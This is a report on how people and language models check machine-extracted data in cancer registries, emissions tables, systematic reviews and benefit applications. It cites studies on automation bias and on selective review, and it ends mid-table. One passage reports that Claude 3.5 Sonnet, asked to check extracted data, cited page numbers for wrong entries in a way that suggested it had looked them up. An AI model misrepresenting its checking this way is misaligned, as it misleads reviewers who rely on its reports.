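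The audit included 243 reports from the unchecked half, and the reviewers found none of them reportable, which is somewhat reassuring. But zero out of 243 is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to 1.2%. That would be about 2,500 missed reports, five times the number counted in the test for the Kentucky model. A registry that wanted a tighter limit would need to check several thousand rejected reports.

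### How generative models compare

British Columbia's registry uses a generative model for reports on which its trained classifiers disagree. *ELM* (Gondara, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) describes six classifiers that sort reports into 19 tumour groups. Three read the beginning of each report and three read the end. If at least five agree, the system normally accepts their answer. Otherwise Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model from 2024, chooses from a short list, usually two to four groups. The model also handles four groups known to be difficult, such as skin cancer, even when the classifiers agree.

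On 2,058 reports, the classifiers alone had an F1 score of 0.91, Mistral Nemo alone had 0.88, and the combination had 0.94. The gains were largest in some of the harder groups, where the score rose from 0.76 to 0.88 for leukaemia and from 0.76 to 0.89 for lymphoma. The short list probably helped, since Mistral Nemo had to choose from all 19 groups when working alone.

Staff still review the 15–20% of reports that go to the generative model, along with the difficult groups and a random 5% of reports. Gondara and colleagues estimate that this cuts manual review by 60–70% and saves 900 hours a year. But reviewing every report used to take 900 hours a year, so the saving should be closer to 540–630 hours.

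Comparisons between models can be misleading when only one of them abstains. Hanson compared a SEER classifier with Llama 3 8B, a small generative model, at detecting whether a cancer had spread. The classifier's F1 score was 0.960 and Llama's was 0.825, but the classifier had abstained on 27% of reports while Llama answered them all. When the classifier answered every report, it scored 0.878, so more than half of its apparent advantage came from abstaining. It had abstained on 48% of the reports where the cancer had spread and 18% of the rest.

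Accuracy also depends on the field being extracted. *Prompt, Plan, Extract* (2026) compared five open generative models with a trained extractor on lung pathology reports. The best generative model matched the extractor on histology, with an F1 score of 0.991, but on tumour size the best generative model scored 0.849 and the extractor 0.931.

Newer models can do much better without any training on pathology reports. Mallick and Roy (2026), in *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, tested four models on 25 fields from 1,113 oral cancer reports. GLM-5.3-flash, a generative model, got 98.6% of the fields right, but got every field right in only 73.3% of reports. The study did not include a classifier trained on such reports, so it cannot show whether GLM would beat one.

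Mallick and Roy also tested two "decision models", a type of language model introduced in September 2026 that picks from listed options and returns a probability for each. One of them, Tev1, got 91.7% of fields right. Accepting only answers with a probability of at least 0.95 raised accuracy to 98.9% and covered 60.0% of fields.

Tev1 was well calibrated overall, with an expected calibration error of 0.026, but it was badly overconfident on bone invasion. It never chose "bone not resected", the correct answer in 532 reports, and its accuracy on the field was 50.3% despite an average confidence of 0.845. A single confidence threshold for all fields would accept many of these errors.

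In a simulation, sending GLM the 38% of answers with a probability below 0.94 raised accuracy to 98.2%. GLM alone was slightly more accurate, but this approach would let the hospital process most answers on its own computers.

Generative models can also lose accuracy when the reports come from a different source. *Digital Registrar* describes a system built on gpt-oss-20b that was 92.0% accurate on 893 reports from its own institution and 77.5% accurate on 242 from an outside collection. Excluding fields that the outside reports did not contain raised accuracy on that collection to 88.0%, so most of the drop came from missing information.

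Accuracy scores also depend on how a test counts missing answers. *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026) tested five generative models on clinical notes for 5,939 patients. The best models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, had F1 scores of around 0.8 on fields such as grade and laterality. When the stronger models gave an invalid response, they had most often left the value out, and in many cases they explained that the notes did not contain enough information. The smaller models were more likely to guess. The test counted a missing value as an error, but a registry could send those cases to staff.

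## Emissions tables: people checking figures a machine extracted

When a registry or an accounts department escalates a doubtful value, the reviewer often sees the machine's answer and only has to accept or change it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people do this by asking 2,784 online workers in the US to check greenhouse gas figures, presented as AI extractions, against tables from company reports.

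### The task

Companies report their emissions in three "scopes": direct emissions from operations (Scope 1), emissions from purchased electricity (Scope 2), and other emissions along the supply chain, such as those from business travel (Scope 3). Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." The worker marked the figure correct or incorrect. The bottom of the screen listed the rules for a valid figure, for example that it had to cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes.

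The researchers wrote the figures themselves instead of using an AI's output. They imitated four kinds of mistake they had seen language models make in earlier work on such tables: taking a figure from the wrong year, taking one from the wrong scope, getting digits wrong, and breaking the reporting rules.

Every worker checked the same ten tables. The researchers randomly varied three conditions:

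- **Effort.** Some workers had to enter the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect, while the others only had to mark it.
- **First impressions.** The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- **Pay.** Half the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Only the last seven tables counted towards the scores, and four of those had wrong figures. Beck and colleagues measured two kinds of mistake separately. Undercorrection means accepting a wrong figure, and overcorrection means rejecting a right one:

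$$\text{undercorrection} = \frac{\text{wrong figures accepted}}{\text{wrong figures shown}}, \qquad \text{overcorrection} = \frac{\text{right figures rejected}}{\text{right figures shown}}$$

A worker who accepted two of the four wrong figures and rejected one of the three right ones would have an undercorrection rate of 50%, an overcorrection rate of 33% and an accuracy of 57%. A worker who rejected every figure without reading the tables would also be 57% accurate.

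### Which errors people caught

Overall accuracy was 66% to 68%, only about ten percentage points better than rejecting everything. Workers caught 82% of digit errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot, even though the main rules were on the screen.

Workers did even worse on BlackBerry's Scope 2 emissions figure, which was correct. Only 21% judged it correctly. They needed to know the difference between calculating Scope 2 emissions from the local grid's average and from the company's own electricity contracts. The experiment used so few tables that each of these percentages depends heavily on the particular table, and another rule might be easier to apply.

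Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not measure how many of the missed errors came from automation bias. Someone who does not know the rule would probably pick a wrong figure even without a suggestion. Hiding the machine's answer can reduce automation bias, but errors caused by missing knowledge call for better training or a specialist.

Review time did not help identify the difficult figures. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with wrong figures and 55 seconds on tables with right ones.

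### Effort, pay and attitudes

Workers who had to enter a replacement value rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, Beck and colleagues stress that these workers accepted wrong figures more often. The workers' accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who didn't have to enter a value, but the requirement made no clear difference to accuracy once the researchers adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

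Beck and colleagues think people were saving themselves effort. Some workers may instead have gone back to the table for a replacement and found that the original figure was right. The researchers suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a figure takes no more work than accepting it. The experiment did not test this arrangement, which would require a second person to read every table with a rejected figure.

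The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was small and only one worker in ten could win it. Whether the first three figures were correct also made little difference. But all the workers then saw four wrong figures in the next seven, so even those who started with three correct ones soon had reason to distrust the machine. The result is weak evidence of how a reviewer would behave after seeing a thousand correct values.

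A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who were more favourable to AI missed more errors and were less accurate. Both results were more strongly linked to attitude than to age, sex or ethnicity. Sceptical workers, however, rejected more correct figures.

Scepticism helps when most of the figures are wrong, as they were here. It could do more harm than good when most are right, so the result is not a strong reason to hire sceptics as reviewers.

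### What changes when most values are right

Applying these results to a working system requires knowing how often workers caught wrong figures and how often they rejected right ones. If the detection rates for the different kinds of error apply to the four wrong figures that counted, workers caught about 67% of them on average. Since overall accuracy was also 67%, they would then have rejected about a third of the right figures. Most of those rejections came from the BlackBerry table, and workers rejected only about 10% of the right figures in the other two tables.

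The table applies a detection rate of 67% and an overcorrection rate of 10% to 1,000 values. The last column assumes that reviewers fix every error they catch and that every correct value they reject becomes wrong.

| Wrong before review | Caught | Missed | Right values rejected | Wrong after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 571 (as in the experiment) | 383 | 188 | 43 | 231 |
| 200 | 134 | 66 | 80 | 146 |
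| 50 | 33 | 17 | 95 | 112 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 99 | 102 |

With 50 wrong values, review would more than double the number of errors. If $d$ is the detection rate and $o$ is the overcorrection rate, review reduces errors only when the share of wrong values is above

$$\frac{o}{o+d} = \frac{0.10}{0.10+0.67} \approx 13\%$$

The last column is pessimistic, because a reviewer looking for a replacement may realise that the original value was right. But about three quarters of the values that reviewers rejected in the third row would have been right, even if none of those rejections caused an error.

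This is a reason to escalate a small group of outputs in which errors are common, instead of asking people to check everything. In the worked example near the start, 29% of the escalated documents had errors, well above the break-even point.

### When errors are rare

The calculation assumes that people detect the same share of errors however rare the errors are. Research on other tasks suggests that when a target is rare, people miss it more often and raise fewer false alarms, a pattern called the prevalence effect. The lower rows of the table therefore probably show too few missed errors and too many rejections of correct values.

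Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, although they knew the proportion in advance.

Majority votes did not solve the problem. If each person catches a target with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three people catches it with probability

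$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.8$, a majority vote of three people is right with probability about 0.90, so the vote helps. At $p = 0.489$, the students' average, the probability is about 0.484, slightly worse than for one person alone. Sending an item for a second look if any of the three flags it would catch more errors, up to 87% if their mistakes were independent, but it would also produce more false alarms.

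Epping and colleagues then tried two remedies with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Of the unlabelled images, 20% showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in images with known answers and gave people immediate feedback on those. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms, although 20% of the unlabelled images were still cancerous.

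The other remedy was to ask people for a probability instead of a yes or no. The researchers corrected each person's probabilities, averaged nine people's answers for each image, then corrected the average. For each correction, they fitted a scale and a shift using the images with known answers, much like the correction for language model probabilities described earlier. With 20% of the feedback images cancerous, the group missed about 9% of the cancerous cells, compared with 28% when the researchers combined nine yes-or-no answers. Correcting only the individuals' probabilities raised the miss rate to nearly 60%.

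Few offices can pay nine people to check each value, but many could add known errors to a reviewer's queue and give feedback on them. However, the extra false alarms may be a serious problem. If 10 of 1,000 values are wrong, raising the detection rate by one percentage point catches 0.1 more errors on average, while raising the overcorrection rate by the same amount rejects about 10 more correct values.

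People may also check less when a machine is usually right. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research in which operators of highly reliable automated systems checked less as failures became rarer. It also cites vigilance research that found people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch.

Checking less can be sensible when the error rate is low. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than a person, checking figures from companies' financial statements. The prompt set the time for each lookup at 3 minutes and the time lost to each missed error at 10 hours. Nine lookups therefore took 27 minutes, so checking everything was worthwhile if the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%. The model checked more when the stated error rate was higher. It caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup,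 48% with three and 100% with nine.

Neither experiment shows how far people's detection rate falls when they check documents with few errors, because Epping and colleagues studied people looking at cells and *Counting the Bandages* studied a model processing documents.

### When reviewers' answers become the standard

Unlike emissions figures, which are right or wrong, some categories are a matter of judgement. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment with 350 online workers who labelled excerpts from community conversations. The main set came from discussions in New York about COVID-19 vaccination, and the 20 possible labels included "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

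Without suggestions, the workers' majority agreed with 40% of the labels chosen by GPT-4, a 2023 model. When workers saw GPT-4's labels first, agreement rose to 81–87%, depending on how the screen presented the labels. Workers who saw suggestions took longer on average, though they spent some of that time answering an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. The label "Basing decisions on data" applied to 4 of the 200 excerpts without them and 19 with them. Since the labels were subjective, some of the changes may have been improvements. But anyone using the reviewed labels to test GPT-4 would have overestimated how closely it matched people's independent judgement. Its F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against those from people who had seen its suggestions.

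The same problem can affect an escalation threshold. If the threshold is based on decisions by reviewers who saw the machine's answers, the machine will look more accurate than it is, and the threshold may be too low. Agreement between reviewers is also weaker evidence when they have all seen the same suggestion. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, 8% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five workers when they worked alone, and 38% when the screen had already highlighted the labels. The sample used to set a threshold should therefore be labelled by people who have not seen the machine's output.

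### Wrong grades and planted errors

Suggestions can influence people even when the right answer is easy to work out. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The proposed grade was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other, where one answer was correct and the fair grade was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had.

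| Proposed grade | Average distance from fair grade, "colleague" | Average distance from fair grade, "AI" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers found that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, when the grade was too harsh. They found no significant effect when the grade was too lenient, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the one for harsh grades.

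The proposed grade was three points away from the fair one. The teachers' grades were still about 1.5 points or more away on average, whether they believed the proposed grade came from an AI or a colleague. No group graded without a proposed grade, so some of this error may reflect the teachers' own views on grading. Even so, the difference between the AI and colleague labels was small compared with the errors that remained under both.

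The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. This fits the emissions experiment, in which people who viewed AI favourably missed more errors.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in a machine's ratings of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects. They then saw the machine's ratings and explanations, with a warning that it could be wrong. The planted errors changed ratings by at least two points, and 26 of these errors were clear enough to use in the analysis.

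The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning they gave the machine's rating a 1 or 2 out of 5 for agreement. They also gave marks that low to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. The experts knew the area and were looking for mistakes, but the ratings involved judgement, so the task is not directly comparable with finding a wrong year in a table.

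Experts could miss a planted error without it affecting the result, because their own ratings stayed the same unless they revised them. They revised only 21% of their ratings on the items with planted errors. But in ordinary verification, a machine's error remains in the result whenever the reviewer accepts it.

### What to show the reviewer

One way to avoid these effects is to tell reviewers only that the model abstained. In the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, this worked better than showing the model's prediction. But the model had deferred on every image, and participants did not know this because they saw the message on only some of them. The message may have encouraged them to look at those images more carefully. In a queue of only escalated items, every item would carry the message, and that benefit could disappear.

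The model's predictions were also wrong on half of the images, whereas in many review queues most of the machine's answers are right, as they were for 214 of the 300 escalated documents in the worked example. Hiding the machine's answers from reviewers in those queues would remove more useful suggestions than harmful ones, though it could still be worthwhile if the errors are serious.

The clinical experiment by Jabbour and colleagues was closer to reviewing a form, because the AI could withhold one prediction about a patient while showing others. Seeing predictions that were mostly wrong made clinicians less accurate. Withholding those predictions restored some of the lost accuracy, but clinicians then left out more needed treatments than when they worked alone.

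Explaining what abstention meant did not prevent this. Clinicians could not continue until they confirmed that a deferring AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should decide for themselves. Missed treatments increased most among clinicians who had not used AI in their work.

A blank invoice field could mislead a reviewer in the same way, which is another reason to use separate values for "absent" and "unclear".

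The test was also unusually favorable to hiding answers, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. A confidence threshold would withhold many more correct ones.

A compromise, which Dong and colleagues used, is to ask for the reviewer's answer before showing the machine's. On the ratings the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the machine's output. Some of that improvement may have come from rating the videos a second time, and the person who set the reference ratings had also seen the machine's comments. The improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against references based only on the experts' own ratings.

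Showing reviewers the machine's answer can still reveal a mistake that all of them missed. All 12 experts initially accepted one biology video's explanation as essentially correct, but the machine flagged that it placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division.

For a short field such as an invoice total, the reviewer could type the value without seeing the machine's answer, and software could compare the two and send any disagreement to another person. This takes more work than clicking "accept", and it will not catch an error that the reviewer and the machine both make. An organisation could test whether the extra work is worthwhile by hiding the machine's answer on a random half of a sample, then having an expert check both halves.

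## Systematic reviews: checked machine extraction against human extraction

In systematic reviews, researchers have compared checking a machine's output with doing the work by hand, which the emissions experiment did not do. A systematic review gathers the published studies on a question, such as whether a treatment works, and combines their results. Reviewers fill a table with details from each paper, such as the number of participants, their average age and the outcome in each group.

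People make many mistakes when extracting data for systematic reviews. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) cites error rates of 34–36% when one person extracts the data, 16–24% when a second person checks it, and 14–16% when two people extract it independently. Cochrane, known for its rigorous reviews, requires two people to extract outcome data independently.

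### Claude and a checker against two people

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared two methods within six ongoing reviews, on topics from bereavement care to hospital infections. The reviews provided 9,341 data items from 63 studies. In one group, a person extracted the data and a second person checked all of it. In the other, Claude extracted the data and a person checked all of it. The researchers used Claude 2.1, 3 Opus and 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

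Adjudicators then compared the two tables without knowing which group had produced each one. According to an earlier version of the talk, *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024), one adjudicator checked any discrepancy against the paper and decided which table was wrong, a second reviewed every difference, and a third settled disagreements between the first two.

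| | Claude, then a checker | Person, then a checker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed items | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Values in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated values | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The two methods were about equal on major errors, which are errors that could lead to a wrong conclusion if nobody corrected them. The group using Claude made slightly fewer errors overall. Missed items were the most common error in both groups.

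Gartlehner and colleagues also report a positive predictive value of 99.2% for the group using Claude. This measure is normally the share of entered values that are right, which would be about 96% here because misplaced, miscalculated and fabricated values together made up 3.3% of all items. The reported figure is probably higher because the researchers counted most wrong values as missed ones.

The median saving was 41 minutes per study, but results differed widely between reviews. In the tobacco review, the median time fell from 113 to 45 minutes, but in the review of nerve blocks for pain after surgery, it rose from 60 to 85. The researchers also found it hard to track time consistently.

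### What the comparison leaves open

The study tested a whole workflow, in which a person checked every item, and compared the finished tables, so it does not show how many of Claude's errors the checkers caught. A final error rate of 9%, for example, could mean that Claude got 15% of items wrong and the checkers caught 40% of those errors, or that Claude got 10% wrong and the checkers caught only a tenth. Checking is essential in the first case, but in the second it removes few errors for the time it takes.

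In an earlier test by the same group, Claude 2 got 96.3% of 160 items right without a checker. That does not settle the question, because the items came from ten clearly written reports of drug trials. The six reviews were harder, and four of them included non-randomised studies.

Different people worked in the two groups, so some of the two-point difference in accuracy may reflect their skill. The review's topic affected accuracy more than the method did. In preliminary results from two of the reviews, the error rates were 5.5% with Claude and 6.5% without it in one, and 13.6% with Claude and 15.4% without it in the other. The published margin of error for accuracy, about 0.6 points either way, matches a calculation that treats all 9,341 items as independent. The true margin is probably wider because the items, like fields from the same receipt, may not be independent.

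The adjudicators went back to the papers when the two tables differed, so a mistake that appeared in both tables probably counted as correct. The reported error rates may therefore be too low for both methods.

### Whether checking only uncertain items would do

Checking only the items a model is unsure of would save more time. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, report a small test of this on clinical trial protocols, the documents that set out how a trial will run. To build an answer key, they had GPT-5 compare three sets of answers, one from a person and two from older models. GPT-5 chose or wrote the best answer for each item and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Experts reviewed the 40 answers with the lowest confidence and confirmed 35. They also reviewed 24 of the other answers, chosen at random,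 and confirmed them all.

These figures describe the answer key. They do not measure the extraction system, which scored 87.8% against that key.

The samples are too small to justify skipping checks. With no errors in 24 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 11.7%, at 95% confidence. With five errors in 40, it could be from about 4% to 27%. If GPT-5's confidence were unrelated to correctness, all five errors would still fall among the 40 least confident answers about 9% of the time. Showing that the error rate is below 1% would take 299 answers with no errors, the same number as for invoice fields.

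Two larger tests measured how many errors remained when people checked only some of the items. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, used Gemini 3 Flash, a DeepSeek model and a customised version of Gemma 4 to extract 804 results from reports of 30 cancer trials. The system extracted each result over several rounds and labelled it high, medium or low confidence based on how consistent the rounds were.

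*EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used the open model Qwen3.6-27B to fill in 133 columns for each report of a prostate cancer trial. One copy of the model received the whole paper, including page images, and another searched the text for relevant pages. The system sent a cell to a person if the two copies disagreed or a further reading of the cited page did not confirm the value. The table assumes that the person corrects every error in the items they check.

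| System | Items checked | Share of items | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ren and colleagues | Medium and low confidence | 7.8% | 85.8% | 91.2% |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Disagreements and unconfirmed values | 15.6% | 91.7% | 95.2% |
| Ahuja and colleagues | The same, plus cells both copies left blank | 63.4% | 91.7% | 98.0% |

The signals helped find errors. In the first test, only 20 of the 63 medium- and low-confidence results (32%) were right, compared with 90.4% of the high-confidence ones. In the second, checking the uncertain cells would have improved accuracy more than checking the same share of cells (15.6%) at random, which would have raised it only to 93.0%. But in both tests, the uncertain items contained only about 40% of the errors, so reviewers who checked only those items would have missed the rest.

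Ren and colleagues, some of whom work for the company HopeAI, also flag high-confidence results from risky sources, such as blurred graphs or papers with several versions. They attribute 50 of the 71 high-confidence errors to such sources, and correcting these as well would raise overall accuracy to 97.4%. The amount of extra checking depends on how many correct results are also flagged, which the accuracy figures do not show.

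Teams can also choose what to check by type of field. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Claude got 98 of 1,873 items from randomised trials wrong, and 79 of those errors concerned numbers of participants. A team that found a similar pattern in its own pilot could check every participant count and only a sample of the other items.

None of these tests compared selective checking with full checking by real reviewers on the same papers. Even with full checking, 9% of items in the Gartlehner study were still wrong. A team that accepts that error rate might find selective checking good enough for simple details such as the country of a trial, but the evidence is too weak to rely on it for the outcomes that determine a review's conclusions.

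### Omissions and shared mistakes

Comparing two models' copies of a table cannot reveal a value that both left out. In the *EviSearch* test, cells that were blank in both copies made up nearly half the table. Most were rightly blank, because the paper did not report the value. Checking them raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but each check added only about a quarter as much as checking a cell where the copies disagreed. Blanks also take longer to check, because the reviewer has no value to look up. Ahuja and colleagues therefore require the model to list the pages it read before it can leave a cell blank.

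Omissions are common in other tests too. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (Li, Mathrani and Susnjak, 2025) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini were usually right when they gave a value but left out much of the key information.

Using models from different companies does not remove the problem. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extract 384 fields from eight papers on repeat knee surgery in young people. GPT-5.2 gave a wrong or incomplete answer in 56 fields. In 28 of these, Gemini's answer was also incomplete, almost always in the same way, so comparing the two would have missed about half of GPT-5.2's errors. In another 15, both were wrong. At least one model was fully correct in 339 fields, or 88.3%, but when only one was correct, a reviewer would not know which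 to believe. (The researchers report 95.1%, which does not match their counts.)

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) found that extra runs improved agreement with the reference data more when they came from different models than when they repeated one model. Repeated runs can sometimes help, too. When Gartlehner's group reran the Claude 2 test four weeks later, the error rate was similar, but all but one of the errors fell on different items, so comparing the runs would have exposed nearly all of them. Any such comparison calls for caution, however, because the models in *OpenExtract* (2026) tended to agree with each other more than with the human extractors. Agreement may show only that the models interpret an ambiguous instruction in the same way.

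People who start from an empty form also omit things. Babaeipour and colleagues asked 13 clinical research coordinators to extract data from one protocol by hand and, for another, to correct a form that GPT-4o-mini had filled in. The median time they reported was 150 minutes by hand and 90 minutes with the model's help. The average score for information about adverse events, where people working by hand often left fields empty, rose from 46 to 76 out of 100 with the model's help. The score for the criteria for joining a trial fell from 97 to 94, though only 12 forms covered that category. Models helped write the answer key and GPT-4o did the scoring, which may have favoured the forms that a model had filled in.

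### A repeat with Claude Sonnet 4.6

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (June 2026) is a plan for a similar comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6, published before any results. One pair of people will extract and check data from 100 randomised trials involving children. In the other pair, one person will prompt Claude and the other will check its output. A senior researcher who does not know which pair produced which table will settle the differences.

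The researchers again plan not to examine items on which the two pairs agree, so they will miss the errors the pairs share. But they will keep Claude's output from before the human check to test whether Claude can find its own errors when asked. That output could also help show how many errors the human checkers caught, which the earlier study could not show. The researchers will repeat the extraction for 25 trials after a week and after a month to see whether the answers change.

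### When the model checks people

A model can also check data that a person has extracted. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024. They put deliberate errors into data that a person had extracted from ten documents on health and urban planning, then gave the model the data and the documents and asked it to compare them carefully.

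Claude found 2 of the 39 errors: one of the ten wrong publication dates and one of the four unrelated sentences. It missed all seven wrong descriptions of a policy's aim, and did not notice when the researchers swapped whole rows or columns. It also cited page numbers as the source of wrong entries, which could easily convince a reader that it had looked them up.

This was a small test of an old model. The researchers deliberately used simple prompts and gave Claude several documents at once, so a newer model that checks one item at a time might do much better. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, caught far more of the planted errors in financial statements when it made more lookups.

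Models may be more useful if they extract the data without seeing the person's answers, though a person would still have to settle each difference. The ten-paper test of Claude 2 found 21 minor errors in the human data this way. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) compared two tools' extractions with human data from 30 articles. Precision and recall were both 92% for Elicit, a research tool, and 91% and 89% for ChatGPT.

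A system should also not delete a value just because a model fails to confirm it. Ahuja and colleagues tested a version of their system that removed any value a second reading of the page failed to confirm, and 53% of the values it removed for this reason were correct. Their final version keeps such values and sends them to a person.

Review teams already use newer models to check extraction. In *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, two people extracted the data before consulting Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination*, which has a single human author, used Claude Opus 4.8 to check extracted data against the papers. Stewart-Evans and colleagues recommend that teams measure and report how well such checks work. Teams could measure this with little effort by planting a few dozen known errors in a copy of the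 data table.

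## Benefit and grant applications: review capacity, reviewer error and legal duties

Public agencies check applications for grants and benefits against the documents applicants send in. A wrong output can lead an agency to deny a household money, or to pay it money that the agency later reclaims. A slow decision also harms the applicant. Agencies rarely have enough staff to check everything carefully, and some laws require a person to take part in the decision.

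### Matching grant claims to documents

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for checking Portuguese applications for public funding for home improvements, such as new windows and solar panels. About 80,000 applications arrived, with an average of eleven documents each, and reviewers had a checklist of more than 80 items for each one.

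GPT-4o extracts values such as the invoice total from the documents, and software compares them with what the applicant entered on the form. The system labels a match "No Verification Needed" and a mismatch "Manual Check", without using a confidence score. A misread digit will usually cause a mismatch, so most extraction mistakes should lead to an unnecessary check instead of an undetected error. But the comparison cannot detect a false invoice if the applicant copied its total correctly.

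The researchers tested the system on 200 applications with about 7,000 checked fields. On average, they counted 76% of the verifications as needing no human intervention because they were either correct or wrong in an obvious way, such as a misplaced digit or a wrong capital letter. Someone still has to see an obvious mistake to correct it, so the 76% is not the same as coverage.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with the finding that 88% of the outputs were accurate. If no correct output needed intervention, the share of outputs needing none would be at least 88%. Perhaps a correct warning about a mismatch counted as accurate but still needed a person to intervene, or the average gave each section of the form equal weight.

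Marques and colleagues sorted the errors into four categories:

- minor errors, which a reviewer can recognise at once, such as misspellings and false alerts
- false positives, where the system misses a real discrepancy
- false negatives, where it flags a discrepancy that does not exist
- reading errors, where the model cannot read or process a file

"Positive" here means an item passes the check, so a false positive is a silent error. The researchers describe false positives and reading errors as rare. But 80,000 applications with 35 fields each contain 2.8 million fields, so missing a discrepancy in one field per thousand would leave 2,800 silent errors.

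The sample was spread evenly across the types of improvement, so water efficiency (0.5% of applications) counted as much as heating and cooling (48%). The share could therefore be quite different for the real mix of applications.

Reviewers' productivity rose by about 20%, much less than you might expect from the 76%, because they still had a lot of other work on each application. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. Marques and colleagues think this is because reviewers made fewer mistakes, but it was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in the applications or in the reviewers' experience may also have contributed.

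### A simulation of food-benefit reviews

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate is 6% or higher. This rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by total benefits.

Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated ways for states to catch errors before paying. In one, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and experienced staff search the riskiest for errors. In another, a language model compares each case's documents with the caseworker's entries and flags specific discrepancies for staff to check. In a combined approach, staff check all the flags first, then search the unflagged cases in order of risk.

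No language model read any cases for this study. The errors are real, and so are their sizes and recorded causes, which come from state auditors' intensive reviews of random samples of cases. The risk scores come from a model trained on records from 2022 and 2023 and applied to cases from 2024. The main assumptions were:

| Assumption | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Detectable errors that the AI flags | 80% |
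| Flags that point to a real error | 80% |
| Real flagged errors that reviewers correct | 80% |
| Time to check a flag | 5 minutes |
| Chance that an ordinary check corrects all errors in one part of a case | 50% |
| Time for that ordinary check | 10 minutes |

Chohlas-Wood also had to assume which errors the AI could detect. A wage that a caseworker mistyped from a payslip counts as detectable, but income from a job the applicant never mentioned does not.

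Of the 49 jurisdictions in the simulation, 27 started at or above the 6% limit. Risk-based review brought 25 of them below it, AI flags alone brought 19, and the combined approach brought 26. Where both could reach the target, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much as the combined approach. These costs cover review time but not building the system.

The results also depend on the share of flagged real errors that reviewers correct. The table shows how many of the 27 jurisdictions reached the target at different shares.

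| Flagged errors corrected | AI flags only | Combined approach |
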